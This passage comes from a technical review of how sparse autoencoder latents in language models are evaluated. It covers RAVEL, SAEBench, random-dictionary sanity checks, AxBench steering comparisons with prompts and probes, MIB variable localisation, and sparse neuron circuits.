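A latent may have the effect its label predicts and many others. RAVEL, a test that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures both the intended effect and the unintended ones. The version in *SAEBench* uses facts about cities and Nobel laureates. To change the country of Paris, the researchers encode the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copy some of Tokyo's latent values to Paris, decode the result and let the model continue. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same, and the final score is their average.

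Here are some invented results for one such edit:

| Latents copied from Tokyo to Paris | Country becomes Japan (cause) | Language stays French (isolation) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| All | 95% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Latents for the country only | 80% | 90% | 0.85 |
| A latent that mixes country and language | 80% | 30% | 0.55 |

Doing nothing scores about 0.5, so 0.6 is a poor result. By comparison, *SAEBench* reports 0.87 for a supervised method that could also learn new directions.

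The same test would work for spelling. Copying the value of the "starts with S" latent from "sun" to "dog" should make the model answer "S" for the first letter but still treat "dog" as an animal. Copying the "short" latent instead might also make the model answer "S", which passes on cause, but change other attributes of "dog", which fails on isolation.

Several things limit what a RAVEL score shows. The researchers choose which latents to copy by training an on-off switch for each latent on 7,000 labelled examples. A high score is therefore evidence about a set of latents that an optimiser selected for the task, not about any latent's label. *SAEBench* also leaves out the error term in this test because including it lowered the scores. As a result, even an edit that copies nothing changes the activation. Even a good dictionary can get a low isolation score. If the model infers a city's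 language from its country, then a perfectly clean edit to the country should change the language too.

### Removing a concept

A successful steering edit may need only one of the latents that carry a concept, but removing the concept requires finding all of them. *SAEBench* tests removal with the automated version of SHIFT and with targeted probe perturbation. The latter trains a probe for each of several classes, ablates the latents most relevant to one class, and compares the drop in that probe's accuracy with the drop in the others'.

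To apply the test to letters, one would ablate the main latents for S and check the probes for all letters. If the S probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 60% and the other probes' accuracy fell from 98% to 96%, the drops would differ by 36 percentage points. A small difference could mean that the ablation missed some S latents, such as the one for "short", so the S probe lost little accuracy, or that it also removed information about other letters, so their probes lost accuracy too.

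Both tests are fast because they never run the rest of the language model, but this means they cannot provide evidence for or against the claim that the model uses a latent. They are also the two scores that Chanin's audit faulted.

### Comparing with a supervised dictionary

When an edit to a latent fails, the latent may be a poor match for the concept, or the model may not use the concept at that point. In 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda proposed a way to tell these explanations apart. They used a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Earlier work had found the circuit for this task, so they knew which properties of the sentence mattered and could use labels to build a supervised dictionary of those properties. They then compared SAEs against this dictionary.

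For spelling, a simple supervised direction is the average activation on S-words minus the average on all words. If removing this direction lowers the score for "S" by 4, while ablating the "starts with S" latent lowers it by only 1, the activation contains a usable S direction that the latent mostly fails to capture. If neither edit has an effect, the latent may not be the problem, and the next step is to test another layer or token.

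This comparison needs labels and some knowledge of the circuit, so *SAEBench* describes it as hard to scale. It works best as a calibration on behaviours that researchers already understand. It can't validate a latent for a concept that nobody knew to look for, although finding such concepts is a main reason for training an SAE.

### Several concepts at once

RAVEL checks a few related facts, while Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether steering one concept disturbs unrelated ones. They generated sentences with known values for four properties: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as science or fantasy). They could also control how often two values appeared together, for example by making most sentences about science positive. They then trained several kinds of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B activations from these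 sentences.

The latents looked well separated by the usual measures, which compare activations with labels. Most latents responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents. Adding latents to a probe kept improving it noticeably until it had at least ten.

For the causal test, Mueller and colleagues chose the latent with the largest gradient attribution for each concept value, set it to five times its maximum activation, and measured the change in every concept with probes on the last layer. They defined a latent's selectivity as

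$$\frac{\text{size of the effect on its own concept}}{\text{sum of the sizes of its effects on unrelated concepts}}$$

Mean selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 for all three kinds of SAE in both models when the concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the training data. With eight unrelated values that could change, a selectivity of 0.25 means the average side effect is half as large as the intended effect. A few latents did much better, scoring around 1. Raising the correlation to 0.9 usually made little difference, so confounded training data can't be the main cause of the side effects.

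The side effects were predictable, because steering two latents together changed a concept by almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each one alone. The latents therefore acted independently, but each also affected concepts other than its own. This matters for circuits because two latents that don't interact can still both change the same answer.

The best available latents may have better selectivity scores than the ones tested, because the study chose latents using gradients, which are a poor guide for edits this large. The sentences were also simple and artificial. But the study refutes the assumption that editing a latent which responds to one concept will change only that concept. A researcher who steers with the S latent should therefore also measure effects on things other than spelling.

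### Would a partly random dictionary pass?

If a dictionary with random parts passes these tests as easily as a fully trained one, a pass is poor evidence that training found anything in the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three such dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The first had fixed random decoder directions. In the second, the decoder directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a fixed random encoder, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

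The headline results are close. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for causal editing with RAVEL, against 0.72. But these figures come from the best random baseline on each measure. The full results for Batch TopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are more varied:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
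|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Doing nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the dictionary with fully random directions makes almost no successful edits. Only the dictionary whose directions could move matches the trained SAE. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE had a significantly higher editing score in 20 of 30 comparisons. Many of the other 10 are uninformative, because even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 at the other two layers.

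"Near a random start" also allows more learning than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with a random vector $r$ and still point substantially towards a concept's direction $u$:

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

In a space with thousands of dimensions, $r$ and $u$ are almost perpendicular, so $d$ has a similarity of about 0.6 with $u$, roughly the same as latent 6510 has with the probe's "starts with S" direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary has practically no chance of containing a given concept's direction, but the calculation covers only close matches, and a looser match may be enough for an edit. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.712 and 0.681. With no movement at all, it was about 0.55. This suggests that the part of the direction that training can change matters for editing.

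A simpler explanation for the interpretability result is that the score depends on which texts activate a latent, and the encoder was still trained in the dictionaries with random decoder directions. A latent can therefore fire on a clear set of texts and write an almost meaningless vector. When the encoder was fixed at random instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well while missing most of the directions that make it up.

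A dictionary's average score means little without a random baseline trained on the same data. For example, a score of 0.72 on RAVEL is unimpressive if partly random dictionaries score 0.73. This doesn't mean that trained latents are random, or that well-controlled edits to particular latents are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. Someone testing the S latent could make a similar comparison by finding the best "starts with S" latent in a partly random dictionary and running the same tests on it.

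A related control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on randomised models got similar average scores in several settings. Such scores can reflect structure that existed before the language model was trained.

### Which evidence supports which claim?

Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence separately for each kind of claim. Applied to the S latent, their ranking looks like this:

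| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent detects words that start with S | Selected examples that activate it | The label predicts activation on new S-words and other words | The label survives near misses and distinguishes the latent from similar ones |
| Its activation predicts whether the model will answer "S" | A correlation in the data used to find it | Accurate predictions on new data, compared with a baseline | The predictions hold in other settings, against baselines with the same labels, after checks for confounding |
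| The model uses it to spell | It is active during spelling, or an edit without controls changes the answer | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Words that differ in the relevant property, control of the SAE's error, and tests of other pathways all support the claim |
| Editing it controls the answer | A few selected successes | Better results than a baseline, with other abilities checked | Equally careful selection for the baseline, and checks of robustness, side effects and persistence |

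Evidence that is strong for one row may be weaker for another. An edit that reliably makes the model answer "S", with no side effects, would be strong evidence of control but only moderate evidence that the model normally uses the latent, because the edit could work through a dormant pathway.

The ranking is also based on the kind of test, not on how much a test covers. Chanin and colleagues' pair of ablations on "short" ranks above an ordinary ablation because it ruled out the word's meaning as an explanation. But it covered only one word and did not identify the later components that read the S direction.

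## Do latents work better than neurons, probes or prompts?

A latent with an accurate label may still be less useful than a method that takes less compute. Researchers who know which concept they want can prompt the model, train a probe or compute a direction from labelled examples. They can also look for circuits among the model's own neurons, which doesn't require training a dictionary. Studies since 2025 have compared latents with these alternatives for steering a model, locating a known variable and finding circuits.

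### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of making a model write about a given concept, using the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each. Its 500 concepts came from published labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent already labelled with it. It scored steering from 0 to 2, and Wang and colleagues later used the same score for their 90 dictionaries.

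The supervised methods had 144 training texts per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 that express the concept, and the other 72 were ordinary answers from the model to be steered. The simplest method, difference in means, steers along the average activation on the texts with the concept minus the average on the others:

$$d = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}$$

Wu and colleagues tested the methods that add a direction at 14 strengths on five instructions per concept, then scored the best strength on five other instructions. They also measured how well each method detects the concept in new texts, including texts that use a related word in another sense.

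| Method | Detection (1 = perfect, 0.5 = chance) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A language model wrote the prompt, an instruction to include the concept. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which the paper introduced, trains a single direction to detect the concept and to make the model write text that expresses it.

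Prompting scored more than five times as high as the latents. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the latents' score barely changed. Difference in means had a smaller lead, outscoring the latents on about 59% of concepts.

Using the training texts to choose a latent greatly improved detection but not steering. The gap was larger for the probe, which was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents. A two-dimensional example suggests why a good detector can steer poorly. Suppose a concept adds $c$ to the first coordinate, and something unrelated adds $n$ to both, so the activation is $(c + n,\, n)$. The best detector subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels $n$ and leaves $c$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But the concept moves the activation only along $(1, 0)$, which is also the direction of the difference in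 means if $n$ is independent of $c$. Steering with the detector therefore also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept does not change.

A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on the detection test, so the test mostly measures how well a method spots vocabulary. Results for probes depend heavily on which probe a study uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 that seem to disagree. Gallifant and colleagues found that classifiers built on latents did well compared with classifiers that read only the last token's activation. When Kantamneni and colleagues let ordinary probes combine information from all tokens, much of the latents' apparent advantage disappeared.

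Wu and colleagues accept that the latents steered poorly partly because of their automatic labels, which often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

### What the 2026 reply changed

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that latents steer much better when researchers choose and label them more carefully. They took their labels from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a latent was active, and predicted a tag if that share passed a threshold. They scored how well each latent matched each tag using an F1 score adjusted for how common the tag is. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores (the measure from Arad and colleagues), and kept the top 50 pairs.

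Jørgensen and Hansen also clamped the latent on every token and kept the error term, whereas Wu and colleagues had added a multiple of the decoder direction. They chose the clamped value separately for each latent from 20 options, using cross-validation on 20 instructions. Wu and colleagues write that in AxBench they too chose the strength separately for every concept, so the differences in how the two papers chose it are Jørgensen and Hansen's finer range of values and larger number of instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen present the separate choice itself as a departure, saying that AxBench used one strength for all latents.

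The experiments used Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, with the sparsest available dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. For several forums, the average steering score was close to LoRA's AxBench score of about 0.6 on this model, compared with 0.14–0.19 for the original latents. In one example, which scored 1.5, the model had an "alcohol" latent clamped. It correctly answered that "good evening" in French is "Bonsoir", then advised the reader to drink responsibly.

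Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' old labels, to check whether their set-up had inflated the scores. These latents scored about as badly as in AxBench. The latents that their method selected steered better than random ones even under the old labels, so some of the gain comes from choosing better latents, not only from describing them better. Removing the output-score filter or using denser dictionaries made little difference.

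The result is only a partial reversal. Prompting still scored higher, and its scores also rose with the new labels, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. The LoRA figure came from the old concepts, so nobody has shown that latents would match LoRA on the new ones. The test also changed, because AxBench measured how well each concept on a list could be steered, while the reply started from the latents that best matched some tag. The reply gives evidence that a dictionary contains latents that steer well, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find it among them. An attempt to repeat the result on Llama-3.1-8B failed because the researchers could not steer that model well with its public SAEs.

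### Steering towards a language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) measures how well steering can make a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare two of its results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a score that combines using the right language with giving a relevant answer. Difference in means scored 84.5 on the residual stream and 42.3 on SAE latents.

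They warn against attributing the whole gap to the latents. The two scores come from different layers (20 and 25) because the available layers differed and the study reported each method's best settings. The comparison therefore shows only that one complete procedure beat another.

A little algebra supports the caution. If a method averages all the latents' activations over two sets of texts and decodes the difference, the result is

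$$D(\bar z_{+} - \bar z_{-}) = (\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}) - (\bar e_{+} - \bar e_{-})$$

This is the ordinary difference in means, minus the part in the error term. At the same layer and strength, the two methods could therefore differ only because of the error term or latents that the researchers left out. A fair test would keep the layer fixed and vary these one at a time.

### Locating a known variable

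Steering scores depend on how pleasant the output is to read. A more direct way to test a causal claim is to name a variable the model might compute, change only that variable, and check whether the model gives the exact answer that should result. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran this test on several tasks in *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark).

In one task, the prompt says that a box is brown and asks for its colour, with four options labelled by letters. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the options are labelled A to D and "brown" is in fourth place, so the answer is D. In a second prompt, the letters are P to S and "brown" is in second place, so the answer is Q. Patching only the position from the second prompt into the first should produce B, the second letter in the first prompt.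 Patching only the answer letter should produce Q.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part of an activation that behaves like one of these variables. It starts with $k$ random perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix $R$, and patches along them:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + RR^{\top}(h_{\text{other}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The language model stays fixed while gradient descent adjusts $R$ so that the patched model gives the predicted answer, here B, as often as possible. DAS therefore needs labelled pairs of prompts and a hypothesis about the steps between prompt and answer.

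Training used the same information for SAE latents and neurons, but could only turn patching on or off for each unit. Here "neurons" means the coordinates of the residual stream, not the units inside an MLP. The table gives the percentage of patches on Gemma-2-2B that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Coordinates | SAE latents | Whole vector |
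|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Letter of the right option | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Position, in school science questions | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| A city's continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| A city's country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| The carried 1 in an addition | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

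DAS usually did best, as expected, since it can learn new directions for each variable. Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point. Its higher scores don't prove that the model uses these directions, because DAS is trained for the same kind of success that the test measures and can find dormant pathways.

More surprisingly, coordinates of the residual stream matched or beat the latents on nearly every variable, though they have no special status. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. For the position of the right option, patching the latents at the best layer did worse than patching the whole vector.

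The error term may explain part of the gap. Switching on every coordinate copies the whole activation, but switching on every latent omits whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Too little training data can't be the main reason, since the science questions have far more examples than the multiple-choice task and show a similar gap. It may still contribute on the multiple-choice task, where about 100 training examples may be too few to set thousands of switches.

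None of the methods found the carried 1 in Gemma, and they found only faint signs of it in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it nonlinearly. Later entries to the benchmark explored the second possibility by using nonlinear functions, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that these methods located variables substantially better. But a flexible enough function could compute the variable itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model had already computed it.

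### Circuits of neurons

The main evidence for latents over neurons had come from Marks and colleagues, whose neuron circuits on Gemma-2-2B were about 100 times as large as their latent circuits. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this comparison used the wrong neurons and a poor method of scoring them.

The 2024 comparison counted coordinates of each MLP's output, after a projection to the width of the residual stream has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues counted the neurons themselves, before the projection. On Llama-3.1-8B, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of latents.

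A different attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It runs the model normally, then treats part of each nonlinear step as a constant when it computes gradients. It holds attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed, as in an attribution graph. Llama's MLPs use the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(y) = y\,\sigma(y)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and RelP holds $\sigma(y)$ at its value from the run. The gradient is then the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point, not the slope of the curve at that point. Applied to this function alone, integrated gradients from zero to $y$ would give the same result, but RelP needs only one backward pass.

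One more correction is necessary because each neuron in these MLPs multiplies two functions of its input. Suppose that, with $\sigma$ fixed, a neuron computes $x \times 2x$. At $x = 3$ its value is 18 and its slope is 12, so multiplying the slope by the input gives 36, twice the true value. RelP halves the gradient at every such product, which keeps the attributions equal in total to the quantity that they explain. The score of a neuron $v$ is then

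$$(v_{\text{clean}} - v_{\text{patch}}) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

with the derivative taken in the modified model. Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

The experiments used the same four kinds of subject-verb agreement as the 2024 study, with 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 to test it. About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, similar to the results for latents from SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. Neurons also did well when the method used single prompts instead of pairs. Tests on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B supported the same conclusion.

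This undercuts the claim that small circuits require a dictionary, at least for grammar. But the neuron circuits are less simple than they look. Their nodes are all MLP neurons, so the attention layers keep working as usual, while the 2024 circuits also had to account for attention. The node count also leaves out the connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges, they had to keep about 100,000 to preserve more than 80% of the performance, which is too many for anyone to read.

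RelP itself may not be a large improvement in every setting. MIB's test of circuits made from whole attention heads and MLPs measures how far faithfulness is from its ideal value of 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes. On Llama-3.1-8B, RelP averaged 0.08, the same as ordinary attribution patching and slightly better than integrated gradients, which averaged 0.10.

To check whether a small circuit's parts were meaningful, Arora and colleagues also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama model, then used automatic descriptions to pick 23 and sort them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, much as in the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron usually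 made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

The labels fit the neurons less closely than the diagram suggests. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'". Editing the general "state" group never changed the model's top answer. The researchers had also seen the Haiku graph, so they knew which groups to look for among the 257.

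### Finding what nobody was looking for

All these comparisons start with something a person has already named. Difference in means and probes require labelled examples, DAS requires a hypothesis about the model's steps, and a prompt has to mention the concept. Training an SAE requires none of these. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a supervised probe for a known target and a direct activation direction for control. They see a stronger case for SAEs where a reusable set of latents helps with discovery or serves many questions.

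For example, MIB looked for a carried 1 when Gemma and Llama did addition, and found almost nothing. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found latents for the final digit and rough size, which a researcher thinking only of the schoolbook method would not have written labels for. Because the models differ, these latents don't show what Gemma or Llama does instead of carrying, but they give researchers something else to look for, which a supervised search for a carried 1 can't do.

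Other discoveries are also individual cases that researchers chose to report, such as the two mechanisms for predicting "to" that Marks and colleagues separated with an automatic search. There is no count of how often the same effort failed. Average interpretability scores can't replace that count, because partly random dictionaries score almost as well.

The discovery argument is also weak against neurons, which need no labels either. Latents would be better than neurons for discovery only if they made unexpected mechanisms easier to recognise. The Dallas experiment can't show whether they do, because its categories came from earlier work on transcoder latents.

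AxBench and MIB can't measure discovery, because they give no credit for finding a variable they don't already include. In a suitable test, researchers would hide an unusual mechanism in a model and give separate groups the same amount of time to find it using latents, neurons or ordinary prompting. None of the studies compared here did this.

AxBench offers indirect evidence that SAE latents can help researchers find concepts to test. Wu and colleagues released training data for about 16,000 concepts, whose names came from labels for SAE latents. Generating a training example cost less than $0.00006, so a supervised direction is cheap once somebody has named the concept. A researcher could likewise use an SAE dictionary to suggest a concept, then compute the direction for the experiment from labelled examples.
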